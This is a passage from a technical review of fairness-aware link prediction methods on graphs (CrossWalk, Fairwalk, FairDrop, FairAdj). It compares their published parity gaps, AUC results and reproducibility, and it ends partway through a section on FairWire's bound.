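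In both networks, CrossWalk reduced disparity more than Fairwalk did. The paper shows the results in bar charts and calls the loss of accuracy "slight" without giving a number. Some link types also have very few examples. The Twitter network has only 74 links between conservatives, so each run tested about seven of them along with seven non-links, and one changed prediction moves the accuracy for that type by seven percentage points. Averaging over five runs reduces the noise, but it could still account for much of the measured variance.

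Khajehnejad and colleagues also report gains in classifying nodes and in influence maximization, which means choosing the people from whom a message will spread furthest.

Attempts to reproduce the experiments had mixed results. *[Re] CrossWalk*, which used code rewritten from scratch, partly reproduced the fairness gains for node classification and influence maximization but did not reproduce them for link prediction. *Reproducibility study of the Fairness-enhanced Node Representation Learning* found results in line with the original, but it adds that the original paper left out key parameter settings and that the randomness of the walks makes it hard to judge how close the match is. The link prediction gains are therefore the least certain of the original paper's results.

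### What extreme settings do to the embeddings

Vetter, Forth and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Through Controlled (Un)Awareness in Node Embeddings*, studied how CrossWalk's parameters affect the information in the embeddings. They took nine pieces of the social network Pokec, each with between 2,504 and 49,222 users, and treated location as the sensitive attribute. They then tried to predict each user's location from the embeddings, given the locations of half of the users. They didn't test link prediction.

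With α = 0.99 and *p* = 15, the highest values Vetter and colleagues tried, location was harder to predict from CrossWalk's embeddings than from node2vec's. The effect was largest for small groups, whose members became almost impossible to classify. With α = 0.01 and *p* = 1, location was easier to predict than with node2vec. Vetter and colleagues warn that someone could use CrossWalk in this way to pick out members of a minority. The ten-neighbour example showed a milder form of this problem with α.

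Even at the high settings, CrossWalk never mixed the embeddings of towns that were far apart. Vetter and colleagues suggest that too few edges joined these towns for the walks to cross between them. Like Fairwalk, CrossWalk can't add missing edges.

They also tested how well the same embeddings predict users' age group. Predictions were less accurate at both extreme settings, and no setting did better than node2vec. The correction therefore removes or obscures some information unrelated to the attribute it targets, which is a reason to expect some loss of accuracy in link prediction too.

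### Measuring disparity at each distance

The most useful comparison of node2vec, Fairwalk and CrossWalk is in Marey and colleagues' March 2026 paper on *k*-hop fairness, which measures disparity separately at each distance.

For a person *v* and a distance *k*, take everyone exactly *k* steps away, add up the model's scores for those who belong to group *b*, and divide by the total number of people at that distance. Averaging the result over all members of group *a* who have anyone at that distance gives the exposure of group *a* to group *b*, written $\phi^{(k)}_{a \to b}$. The disparity at distance *k* is the largest difference between two groups' exposure to the same group:

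$$NF^{(k)} = \max_{b}\ \max_{a \neq a'} \left|\phi^{(k)}_{a \to b} - \phi^{(k)}_{a' \to b}\right|$$

Replacing every score with 1 gives the disparity of the graph itself. If women's neighbours are 80% women and men's neighbours are 20% women, the graph's disparity at distance 1 is 0.6.

Unlike the parity gap, which weights every pair equally, this measure weights every person equally, so a few well-connected people can't dominate the result. But it depends on the general level of the scores as well as on how the model treats the groups. A model that scores every pair 0.5 has half the disparity of the graph, and one that scores every pair 0.1 has a tenth of it, although neither distinguishes between groups.

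### Node2vec, Fairwalk and CrossWalk compared

Marey and colleagues trained each method on 80% of the edges, used logistic regression to score pairs, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The next table has their results for four real networks. They describe Citeseer as a co-authorship network.

| Network and sensitive attribute | Method | Disparity, distance 1 | Disparity, distance 2 | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | AUC |
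|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs, political leaning | node2vec | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| | Fairwalk | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| | CrossWalk | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Pokec, region | node2vec | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| | Fairwalk | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| | CrossWalk | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Facebook, gender | node2vec | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
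| | Fairwalk | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| | CrossWalk | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Citeseer, research field | node2vec | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| | Fairwalk | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| | CrossWalk | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On Polblogs, both corrections cut the parity gap by more than half but lowered AUC by eight or nine points. Some of the improvement in parity may come from the loss of accuracy itself, since less confident predictions have scores closer to 0.5, which shrinks every gap between average scores. The published averages don't separate this effect from a real change in how the model treats cross-group pairs. The choice of model also mattered about as much as the correction. An ordinary GNN with no correction had a parity gap of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.89.

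Disparity between direct neighbours fell much less, from 0.62 to 0.54 with Fairwalk and 0.52 with CrossWalk. I don't count this heavily against either method, since pairs at distance 1 are already linked, and any model that recognises existing links will reproduce their mix. Distance 2 is more relevant to friend suggestions, and disparity there fell from 0.35 to 0.27 with Fairwalk and 0.29 with CrossWalk. At distance 4 it rose from 0.05 to 0.12 with Fairwalk and 0.18 with CrossWalk.

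CrossWalk did no better than Fairwalk on Polblogs or Pokec, apart from a two-point gain in AUC on Pokec, where it changed very little. With two groups and α near 0.5, random walks in both methods cross between groups at about the same rate from anyone who has neighbours in both. The methods then differ mainly in how they treat people further from the border. A well-connected network may have few such people, which would help explain why CrossWalk did no better.

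### Why CrossWalk's AUC fell to 0.57

The large drop was on the Facebook network, where CrossWalk's AUC was 0.57 and Fairwalk's was 0.92. Almost nothing needed correcting there, since node2vec's parity gap was already 0.01. CrossWalk's AUC was even lower on Citeseer, at 0.52, and Marey and colleagues give no explanation.

They also tested FairMILE and UGE, two unrelated methods for learning fair embeddings. On Citeseer, CrossWalk, FairMILE and UGE have exactly the same disparity at all six distances (0.30, 0.26, 0.22, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.10), parity and equal opportunity gaps of 0.00, and AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52. On Facebook, the three differ by at most 0.01 on every fairness measure, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.58. Three different algorithms are unlikely to agree this closely by making the same corrections, but they would if all three gave nearly every pair the same score, because the disparity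 would then depend only on the graph. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of edges and non-edges gives every pair a score of about 0.5 when its inputs contain almost no information about which pairs are linked.

If so, CrossWalk's perfect zeros on these two networks result from a failed model and don't measure fairness. It is less clear why the embeddings were uninformative. Citeseer is sparse, with fewer than three links per node, so many nodes could have neighbours whose *m* is zero, and a program that handles this case badly could ruin the walks. That can't easily explain the Facebook result, because people there have about 52 links each. Unsuitable parameters or a mistake in the code could also be the cause. CrossWalk doesn't always fail this way, since it matched node2vec's AUC on Pokec.

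Fairwalk's result on Citeseer is odd too. Its fairness measures are almost the same as node2vec's, which suggests the walks barely changed, yet its AUC is six points higher. Differences of a few points in this table may therefore come from how the researchers ran each method.

### Correcting one distance at a time

Marey and colleagues propose two corrections of their own. The first adds edges to the graph. For every unlinked pair, it estimates how much a new edge would reduce the graph's disparity at a chosen distance, then adds the edge with the largest reduction and repeats. Because a new edge shortens many paths, it also changes the disparity at other distances. On Polblogs, reducing the disparity at distance 2 also reduced it at distance 1 but increased it at distance 3. In this experiment they measured only the graph's own disparity and did not train a model on the altered graphs, so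 the effect on predictions is unknown.

The second correction adjusts a trained model's scores, rather than the graph, for pairs at exactly distance *k*, and penalizes large adjustments. On Polblogs at distance 1, it cut the GNN's disparity from 0.56 to 0.10 with no loss of AUC. But nearly all of these pairs were already linked in the training data, so no service would recommend them.

At distance 2, the disparity fell from 0.29 to 0.04, but AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.61 and the equal opportunity gap grew from 0.09 to 0.40. Many of the hidden links join people who share a neighbour, so the correction changed the scores that the test depends on. On Pokec, adjusting node2vec's scores cut the disparity at distance 2 from 0.26 to 0.06, while AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. Neither Fairwalk nor CrossWalk reduced the disparity nearly as much on this network, though neither was designed to reduce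 it.

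## FairDrop: deleting more same-group edges during training

Fairwalk and CrossWalk change random walks, which GNNs don't use. FairDrop changes the graph itself, so it works with both node2vec and GNNs. Spinelli and colleagues based it on edge dropout, which deletes a random share of the edges in each round of training. This keeps the model from fitting the training graph too closely. FairDrop does the same, but deletes same-group edges more often than cross-group ones.

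### How FairDrop thins the graph

At the start of each round, FairDrop goes back to the original graph and decides independently for every edge whether to keep it:

$$P(\text{keep}) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} - \delta & \text{for a same-group edge} \\[1ex] \tfrac{1}{2} + \delta & \text{for a cross-group edge} \end{cases}$$

The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1/2. At δ = 0.25, the value used in all the main tests, the person with eight same-group and two cross-group neighbours keeps on average 2 same-group links (8 × 0.25) and 1.5 cross-group links (2 × 0.75). Cross-group links make up about 43% of the surviving links, up from 20%. No edge is deleted permanently. In 200 rounds, a same-group edge is present in about 50 and a cross-group edge in about 150, so the long-run effect is similar to weighting the two kinds of edge differently.

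The rule comes from randomised response, a survey technique for sensitive questions. The respondent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or to let a second toss choose the answer. FairDrop randomises each edge's label in this way and keeps the edges whose randomised label is "cross-group". (Spinelli and colleagues say that fair coins produce a true answer two-thirds of the time. The correct figure is three-quarters, which corresponds to δ = 0.25.)

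At δ = 0, FairDrop is ordinary dropout, which deletes half of all edges regardless of type. At δ = 1/2, it deletes every same-group edge and keeps every cross-group edge. The graph is then the same in every round, and anyone whose neighbours are all in their own group has no links.

Fairwalk is designed to produce an even split between groups, whereas FairDrop (at δ = 0.25) triples the ratio of cross-group to same-group links, regardless of the starting ratio. A minority member with eight cross-group and two same-group neighbours keeps an average of 6 cross-group links and 0.5 same-group links, and has no same-group links in 56% of rounds. Fairwalk would have given those two same-group links more weight. Someone whose ten neighbours all belong to their own group keeps 2.5 links on average. A GNN then relies more on that person's own features, but FairDrop, like the walk-based methods, can't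 add cross-group links.

For data with several sensitive attributes, Spinelli and colleagues suggest making a separate thinned graph for each attribute and alternating between them during training. With gender and race at δ = 0.25, a link between two women of different races would be kept in 25% of the gender rounds and 75% of the race rounds, or 50% overall. A link between two people who share both attributes would be kept 25% of the time. Spinelli and colleagues did not test this and say it may not be the best approach.

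### Results on three citation networks

The main test used Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, three networks of scientific papers in which the sensitive attribute is the paper's topic. Spinelli and colleagues trained two kinds of GNN. A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights neighbours by a fixed formula based on their degrees, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights. They also ran FairAdj, a method that learns new edge weights, at a weaker and a stronger setting. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten random splits. "Gap" is the demographic parity gap between same-group and cross-group pairs, in percentage points.

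| Method | Cora AUC | Cora gap | Citeseer AUC | Citeseer gap | PubMed AUC | PubMed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, all edges | 88.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.4 | 86.7 ± 1.3 | 42.6 ± 3.7 | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 43.9 ± 1.2 |
| GCN, ordinary dropout | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 56.4 ± 2.4 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 44.9 ± 2.5 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 43.7 ± 1.0 |
| GCN, FairDrop | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 52.9 ± 2.5 | 88.4 ± 1.4 | 42.6 ± 2.5 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.5 |
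| GAT, all edges | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 54.9 ± 2.9 | 85.6 ± 1.9 | 42.4 ± 2.8 | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 42.3 ± 1.7 |
| GAT, ordinary dropout | 88.3 ± 0.8 | 53.7 ± 2.5 | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 42.6 ± 2.5 | 88.8 ± 0.7 | 43.5 ± 1.1 |
| GAT, FairDrop | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 48.9 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.1 | 42.9 ± 2.2 | 87.6 ± 0.7 | 37.4 ± 0.9 |
| FairAdj, weaker | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 40.7 ± 4.1 | 86.7 ± 2.2 | 39.2 ± 3.2 | 84.1 ± 2.2 | 32.3 ± 4.7 |
| FairAdj, stronger | 79.0 ± 1.9 | 32.3 ± 2.8 | 82.5 ± 2.7 | 31.0 ± 3.1 | 82.1 ± 2.0 | 28.9 ± 4.2 |

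With the GCN on Cora, FairDrop raises AUC by 2.1 points and lowers the gap by 0.6. Ordinary dropout raises AUC by the same amount, so the gain comes from deleting edges, not from choosing which ones to delete. The 0.6-point fall in the gap is too small to distinguish from noise, since the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

FairDrop's gap is 3.5 points smaller than ordinary dropout's, which is probably a real difference. So on this network, dropout widens the gap, and keeping more cross-group edges cancels the increase. The pattern is similar on Citeseer, where the GCN's gap is 42.6 both with FairDrop and with no dropout.

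FairDrop reduced the gap more for the attention network. On PubMed, the gap fell from 42.3 to 37.4, while AUC dropped by 1.8 points. On Cora, the gap fell from 54.9 to 48.9 with almost no loss of AUC. Both reductions in the gap are well outside the noise. The gap did not improve on Citeseer.

A later paper from the same group, *Drop Edges and Adapt* (Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane, 2023), did not reproduce the PubMed result. It used a differently configured GAT, which had an AUC of 93.2 and a gap of 45.2 without dropout. FairDrop reduced the gap to 41.7 with an AUC of 89.2, while ordinary dropout reduced it to 40.7 with an AUC of 88.4. In this setup, deleting more same-group edges did not improve parity over ordinary dropout.

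Both papers' comparisons with ordinary dropout are also flawed because the two methods can delete different numbers of edges. Ordinary dropout keeps half of the edges, but if 80% of a network's edges are same-group, FairDrop at δ = 0.25 keeps only 35% (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75). Some of the difference in their results could therefore come from deleting more edges. Neither paper includes a fairer control, which in this example would delete 65% of the edges at random.

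### Parity and speed compared with FairAdj

Spinelli and colleagues describe FairDrop's performance as close to FairAdj's and sometimes better, but FairAdj's stronger setting left a much smaller gap between same-group and cross-group pairs. It reduced the gap on Cora to 32.3, about 20 points below FairDrop's, and its gap was about 12 points smaller on Citeseer and 14 points smaller on PubMed.

FairDrop does better on Cora with the group version of the measure, which compares the average link rates of the seven topics. Its gap was 11.8, against 13.6 for the uncorrected GCN and 23.0 for the stronger FairAdj. On Citeseer, however, FairAdj had the smaller group gap (8.8 against FairDrop's 18.7).

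FairAdj also loses much more accuracy. Its AUC at the stronger setting was 11 points below FairDrop's on Cora and almost 13 below on PubMed. The underlying model may explain part of this difference, since FairAdj uses a variational graph auto-encoder and the other rows use a GCN. But FairAdj's small gap of 11 on DBLP, a co-author network, means little because the 2023 paper reports an AUC of only 57 there, barely better than guessing.

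FairDrop trains much faster than FairAdj, taking 2 seconds on Cora compared with 16 and 41 seconds for the two FairAdj settings. The difference would matter more on a network with millions of members.

### Gaps between individual pair types

The subgroup version of the parity gap, which compares the best-treated and worst-treated pair types, stayed near its maximum on Cora. It was 88.3 with the plain GCN, 90.2 with ordinary dropout and 89.4 with FairDrop. For the attention network, FairDrop raised it from 90.9 to 94.5. Spinelli and colleagues attribute these results to the dataset, which has seven topics and a large majority of same-group edges. FairDrop also does not distinguish between pair types, so it deletes edges within a small, poorly connected topic just as often as edges within the largest one.

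A later study disputes that the dataset is to blame. Nijdam, Sprott and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations*, compared FairDrop with Graphair, which learns to alter both edges and features so that a classifier can't recover the sensitive attribute. They report a subgroup gap on Citeseer of 68.9 for FairDrop and 2.9 for Graphair, and on Cora of 93.6 for FairDrop and 37.9 for Graphair. But Graphair's AUC was lower than FairDrop's, by 10 points on Citeseer and 14 on Cora.

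Graphair's subgroup gap of 2.9 on Citeseer can't be right if it comes from the same predictions as the rest of the row. Its averages for same-group and cross-group pairs differ by 40.5 points, so at least one same-group pair type and one cross-group pair type must differ by that much or more, which means the subgroup gap must be at least 40.5. Graphair's subgroup gaps on Cora and PubMed are also too small, by about a point. Perhaps Nijdam and colleagues took the two measures from different training runs, or one calculation has an error. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence that large subgroup gaps are avoidable.

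The same study tuned FairDrop's learning rate, training length and model size. With the GCN, AUC rose to about 97 on all three networks, but the gap between same-group and cross-group pairs was larger than in the original paper, at 58.2 on Cora and 46.7 on Citeseer. The two papers used slightly different versions of the data.

### Choosing δ

Spinelli and colleagues varied δ in two further experiments. On Citeseer, values between 0.2 and 0.3 gave smaller parity gaps with an equal or better AUC. As δ increased further, AUC eventually fell sharply. They suggest that high values of δ remove the randomness that makes dropout useful, and that the dataset's small size made the problem worse. The first explanation is consistent with the graph being fixed at δ = 1/2.

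On a Facebook network with gender as the attribute, they combined FairDrop with node2vec and found no such trade-off. As δ rose, gender became harder to predict from the embeddings while AUC for link prediction went up. They call this result surprising, and it needs repeating because it comes from a single split of the data. A service using FairDrop would have to search for the best δ on its own network, since that value depends on how many edges the network can lose without harm.

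### Hiding gender and continent in embeddings

For the embedding tests, node2vec ran on a freshly thinned graph for each batch of random walks. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute, either from one person's embedding or from the combined embeddings of two linked people. Scores are accuracy averaged over the groups, so random guessing gives 20% for the five continents in DBLP and 50% for gender on Facebook. The next table shows results for a neural network classifier. DeBayes, one of the comparison methods, supplies group membership to the model separately so that the embeddings don't need to encode it.

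| Network and attribute | Method | Attribute predicted from one embedding | Attribute predicted from a linked pair | Link prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP, continent | DeBayes | 63.9 ± 4.3 | 77.4 ± 3.4 | 91.2 ± 0.7 |
| | Fairwalk | 74.2 ± 4.9 | 81.9 ± 3.0 | 93.5 ± 0.9 |
| | node2vec with FairDrop | 34.4 ± 3.5 | 71.7 ± 3.1 | 88.1 ± 0.6 |
| Facebook, gender | DeBayes | 58.9 ± 1.3 | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 98.5 ± 0.2 |
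| | Fairwalk | 58.9 ± 1.3 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 97.6 ± 0.3 |
| | node2vec with FairDrop | 49.9 ± 1.3 | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 96.7 ± 0.5 |

FairDrop hid the attribute best when the classifier saw single embeddings, though its accuracy was about five points lower than Fairwalk's on DBLP and one point lower on Facebook. However, the classifier identified gender 99% of the time when it saw the embeddings of a linked pair. Spinelli and colleagues think the relationship between the two people gives the classifier extra information. The classifier may instead have learned to recognise individual embeddings, since people on the Facebook network have about 44 links each and nearly everyone in the test links probably also appears in the training links.

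The comparison shows that FairDrop hides these attributes better than Fairwalk. It has no rows for node2vec without FairDrop or with ordinary dropout, so it doesn't show how much information about them FairDrop removes from ordinary embeddings, or whether deleting edges at random would do the same. It also doesn't measure which links the models recommend.

FairDrop was again the fastest. Training on DBLP took 50 seconds, compared with about 280 seconds for Fairwalk and 33 minutes for DeBayes.

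### Papers' topics as the sensitive attribute

All the parity gaps in the original paper come from the citation networks, where a paper's topic stands in for gender or race. Papers mostly cite others on the same topic because those are the relevant ones. Predicting few links between papers on neural networks and papers on genetic algorithms isn't unfair to anyone, and a researcher looking for related work would not want more of them.

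The substitution also affects the parity gap. Suppose a test contains 100 true links and 100 random non-links, and 80 of the true links and 15 of the non-links join papers on the same topic. A perfect model predicts a link for 80 of the 95 same-topic pairs (84%) and 20 of the 105 others (19%), so its parity gap is 65 points, while a model that guesses at random has no gap. On data like this, a better model tends to have a larger gap, which could explain why ordinary dropout and tuning FairDrop each raised both AUC and the gap on Cora, and why FairAdj lowered both.

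Topic is also easy to infer from the features, which record the words in each paper's abstract, and deleting edges doesn't change those words. Spinelli and colleagues acknowledge that FairDrop doesn't address the unfairness that features can cause, and they suggest combining it with other methods. Deleting edges might reduce bias more in a friendship network where gender is hard to infer from people's profiles.

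### Tests on demographic data

The best evidence on this comes from Spinelli and colleagues' 2023 follow-up, which measured parity gaps on DBLP and Facebook and introduced Drop Edges and Adapt (DEA). DEA starts from a trained GNN and adds a small network that learns which edges to delete, while continuing to train the GNN with a penalty on the covariance between its scores and whether a pair of nodes belongs to the same group. These are the results for the GCN.

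| Network and attribute | Training | AUC | Gap, same-group and cross-group | Subgroup gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP, continent | all edges | 86.3 ± 1.8 | 38.2 ± 1.0 | 82.3 ± 9.0 |
| | ordinary dropout | 80.5 ± 1.1 | 30.1 ± 2.0 | 74.7 ± 2.0 |
| | FairDrop | 80.8 ± 1.6 | 27.7 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 5.4 |
| | DEA | 86.1 ± 1.5 | 23.7 ± 1.5 | 69.2 ± 9.2 |
| Facebook, gender | all edges | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 7.5 ± 1.2 |
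| | ordinary dropout | 87.7 ± 0.9 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 11.0 ± 1.0 |
| | FairDrop | 87.7 ± 1.0 | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 10.0 ± 0.5 |
| | DEA | 93.5 ± 0.6 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 6.1 ± 0.7 |

On DBLP, FairDrop cut the gap by 10.5 points, far more than with the GCN on any citation network. But ordinary dropout cut it by 8.1 points, and both methods lowered AUC by more than five points. Dropout had improved AUC on Citeseer, which is just as sparse. The difference is probably that Citeseer has text features, whereas DBLP's features are computed from the graph, so the model has little other information when edges are removed.

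On Facebook, the gap between same-gender and mixed pairs was already almost zero. FairDrop left it about the same, lowered AUC by 3 points and widened the subgroup gap from 7.5 to 10.0. I take this as a warning against applying the method by default, though it did slightly better than ordinary dropout on both gaps.

DEA achieved a smaller gap than FairDrop on DBLP with almost no loss of AUC, and it deleted only about 10% of the edges. Much of its benefit may not depend on deleting edges. On Citeseer, the gap was 42.6 with FairDrop, 25.3 with DEA, and 30.9 with a version of DEA that kept the penalty but deleted no edges.

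Kose and Shen, in *Fairness-aware Adaptive Network Link Prediction*, object that FairDrop's deletion rates ignore the structure of the graph. They instead keep each cross-group edge with a chosen probability *p*, and each same-group edge with probability *p* times the ratio of cross-group to same-group edges. If the whole network has the eight-to-two split and *p* is 0.75, the person with ten neighbours keeps an average of 1.5 edges of each kind. The rule adapts to how homophilous the network is overall, but not to individual people.

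FairDrop also doesn't fully adapt to group size. Kose and Shen want same-group and cross-group pairs to be equally likely to have a link, but equal numbers of edges achieve this only if there are equal numbers of possible pairs. If one of two groups has 80% of the nodes, about 68% of possible pairs are same-group, so with equal numbers of edges, cross-group pairs would be linked about twice as often.

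Kose and Shen tested the rule on Facebook networks from three US universities, with gender as the attribute. It gave a smaller parity gap than a method that deletes edges and hides features at random: 0.95 points versus 1.02 at UCLA, 6.33 versus 6.61 at Oklahoma, and 0.84 versus 1.01 at Berkeley. Accuracy barely changed. With only four runs each and standard deviations of up to 1.05, these differences could easily be noise. They did not run FairDrop for comparison.

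FairDrop did badly when Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*. They thinned graphs with FairDrop, trained a generator on them, and used the generator's synthetic graphs for link prediction. On a network of basketball players, with race as the attribute, NDCG fell from 34.2 for the generator alone to 23.0 or 21.5, depending on FairDrop's setting. The parity gap fell from 0.45 points to 0.21 at one setting but rose to 2.07 at the other. On German credit records, with gender as the attribute, the gap rose from 0.4 to about 8.3.

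Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their formula defines the gap for individuals without explaining how it applies to pairs. Still, the result suggests that deleting edges once and copying the resulting graph can be a poor substitute for generating many different random graphs during training, as FairDrop does.

Other uses of biased edge dropout on demographic data predict facts about people instead of links between them. *Biased Edge Dropout in NIFTY for Fair Graph Representation Learning* (Caldart, Pasa and colleagues, 2022) adds it to NIFTY, a method that trains GNNs on perturbed copies of the data. FairDrop wasn't among the ten methods in the largest comparison on ranked lists, where exposure matters most. Mattos and colleagues tested those methods, and Oldenburg and colleagues re-examined them.

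## Learning new edge weights: FairAdj, FairEGM and optimal transport

FairDrop deletes same-group edges at a fixed rate, regardless of the graph. Other methods use an optimiser to search for edge weights, or other changes to the graph, that reduce a chosen measure of unfairness. *On Dyadic Fairness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes FairAdj, which learns a new weight for every existing edge. The paper uses "dyadic fairness" to mean demographic parity between same-group and cross-group pairs.

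### How edge weights affect the gap

Li and colleagues study models that score a pair by the inner product of its two embeddings. For two groups, they prove that

$$\Delta_{DP} \le Q\,\|\Sigma\|_2\,\delta$$

Here δ is the distance between the two groups' average embeddings, and *Q* is a limit on the length of any embedding. Σ is a matrix that can stretch the embeddings before the multiplication. With a plain inner product, Σ has norm 1. If the two averages coincide, the gap is zero. With a plain inner product and groups of equal size, the algebra in the proof gives a gap of exactly δ²/2, so halving the distance between the averages cuts the gap to a quarter.

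Edge weights determine how much each neighbour counts when a GNN layer averages. Suppose everyone in a group starts with the same numbers, and members of the two groups give average shares *b*₀ and *b*₁ of their weight to the other group. Averaging then multiplies the difference between the groups by 1 − *b*₀ − *b*₁. If both groups give 20% of their weight to the other, the factor is 0.6 (ignoring the weight people give themselves). At 50% it is 0, and the groups become indistinguishable. At 80% it is −0.6, so the groups have swapped places and are as far apart as they would be at 20%. Extra weight on cross-group edges therefore brings the groups closer only until *b*₀ + *b*₁ reaches 1.

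The factor is zero whenever the two shares add up to 1, a condition that different definitions of a fair mix can meet. Fairwalk's even split meets it, and so does random mixing in a network with an 80% majority, where majority members give 20% of their weight to the other group and minority members give 80%.

Real members of a group differ from one another, so the theorem of Li and colleagues gives a range. After one round of averaging, the distance Δ between the group averages satisfies

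$$\alpha_{\min}\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|_\infty - 2\sigma \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \alpha_{\max}\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|_2 + 2\sqrt{M}\,\sigma$$

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages before the round, *M* is the number of features and σ is the furthest that any person's feature lies from the group average. The two α values are the smaller and the larger of

$$\alpha_1 = \left|1 - \frac{m_w}{D_{\max}}\left(\frac{1}{|S_0|}+\frac{1}{|S_1|}\right)\right|, \qquad \alpha_2 = \left|1 - \frac{|\tilde S_0|}{|S_0|} - \frac{|\tilde S_1|}{|S_1|}\right|$$

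Here $m_w$ is the total weight of the cross-group edges, $D_{\max}$ is the largest total weight at any node, $|S_i|$ is the size of a group, and $|\tilde S_i|$ is the number of its members with at least one cross-group edge.

*On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a commentary on the paper, reproduces an illustration with eight people, four in each group, each with one feature. The group averages start at 10 and −10, and one round of averaging shrinks the distance between them from 20 to 12.3. The theorem identifies the quantities that matter, but for this graph, where α₁ is 0.7 and α₂ is 0.5, it only places the new distance between 6 and 18.

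Changing the weights of existing edges can alter α₁ but not α₂, which depends only on which nodes have any cross-group edges. If a tenth of each group has such edges, neither *b*₀ nor *b*₁ can exceed 0.1, and one round of averaging leaves at least 80% of the distance (ignoring σ). FairAdj thus has the same weakness as Fairwalk and FairDrop in segregated parts of a network. Li and colleagues also expect little benefit where the groups are already similar, because differences within each group then outweigh the difference between the groups.

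### How FairAdj learns the weights

FairAdj trains a variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE), the probabilistic version of Kipf and Welling's model. At the start, each person divides a total weight of 1 equally among themselves and their neighbours. Training then alternates between two phases:

- For *T*₁ steps, the edge weights stay fixed while the GNN learns to reconstruct the graph's edges.
- For *T*₂ steps, the GNN stays fixed while the edge weights change. Each step computes the squared difference between the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces it.

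Pairs without an edge keep a weight of zero because Li and colleagues worry that adding edges would misdirect information and damage the embeddings. Each person's weights must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Without constraints on the weights, training became numerically unstable.

After every step, FairAdj restores the second condition by moving to the nearest set of weights that satisfies it. Suppose a step changes someone's three weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The total is now 1.3, so FairAdj subtracts 0.1 from each weight. If the subtraction would make a weight negative, FairAdj sets it to zero, which in effect deletes the edge in one direction. The two ends of an edge have separate weights, so if A and B are friends, A can count for more in B's embedding than B does in A's.

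The number of fairness steps, *T*₂, controls how strong the correction is. More steps let the weights move further from the original graph, which should narrow the gap but also lower accuracy.

### FairAdj's results on a university network

Li and colleagues tested FairAdj on three social networks and three citation networks. The table shows their results for UNC28, a network of 4,018 people at one university, with gender as the sensitive attribute. All values are in percentage points. The last column gives the largest difference, across all classification thresholds, between same-gender and mixed-gender pairs in the share of true links the model misses.

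| Method | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Largest gap in missed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGAE | 87.6 ± 0.6 | 2.24 ± 0.42 | 1.50 ± 0.41 | 7.62 ± 0.84 |
| node2vec | 87.2 ± 0.3 | 2.75 ± 0.78 | 1.30 ± 0.53 | 12.56 ± 1.12 |
| Fairwalk | 87.2 ± 0.3 | 2.79 ± 0.70 | 1.17 ± 0.49 | 12.71 ± 1.11 |
| FairAdj, *T*₂ = 5 | 87.0 ± 0.5 | 1.53 ± 0.35 | 0.32 ± 0.29 | 2.84 ± 0.74 |
| FairAdj, *T*₂ = 20 | 87.0 ± 0.6 | 1.57 ± 0.36 | 0.34 ± 0.31 | 2.76 ± 0.75 |

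On UNC28, FairAdj cut the parity gap by about a third and the gap in missed links by more than 60%, while lowering AUC by 0.6 points. This is a good result, but UNC28 was an easy case because same-gender pairs were only 1.19 times as likely to have a link as mixed pairs, compared with a ratio of almost 20 for same-topic papers on Cora. Raising *T*₂ from 5 to 20 changed nothing on UNC28, although in the comparison with FairDrop the stronger setting narrowed Cora's gap further and lowered AUC further.

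Adversarial training, which trains a GNN to hide group membership from a second model, reached smaller parity gaps than FairAdj but reduced accuracy more. Li and colleagues think the accuracy loss is larger because adversarial training can give similar embeddings to unconnected people from different groups, whereas FairAdj still follows the graph. FairAdj also raised the ratio of cross-group to same-group pairs among the highest-scoring suggestions on UNC28 and Citeseer, but found fewer of the hidden links.

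The ICLR Blog Track commentary objects to parity itself as a goal. Members of marginalised groups often go online to find people like themselves, and more suggestions from outside the group can expose them to hostile users. FairAdj can't make an exception for them because its fairness loss averages over every pair in the network.

### The mix of links that minimises the bound

The theorem behind FairAdj covers two groups and says little about how much cross-group weight is enough. Kose and Shen (2024), in *FairWire*, derive a bound for any number of groups, with two terms that depend on the graph's structure. For a group *k* in a network of *N* people, one of them is

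$$\left|\frac{p_k^{\omega}}{|S_k|} - \frac{p_k^{\chi}}{N-|S_k|}\right|$$

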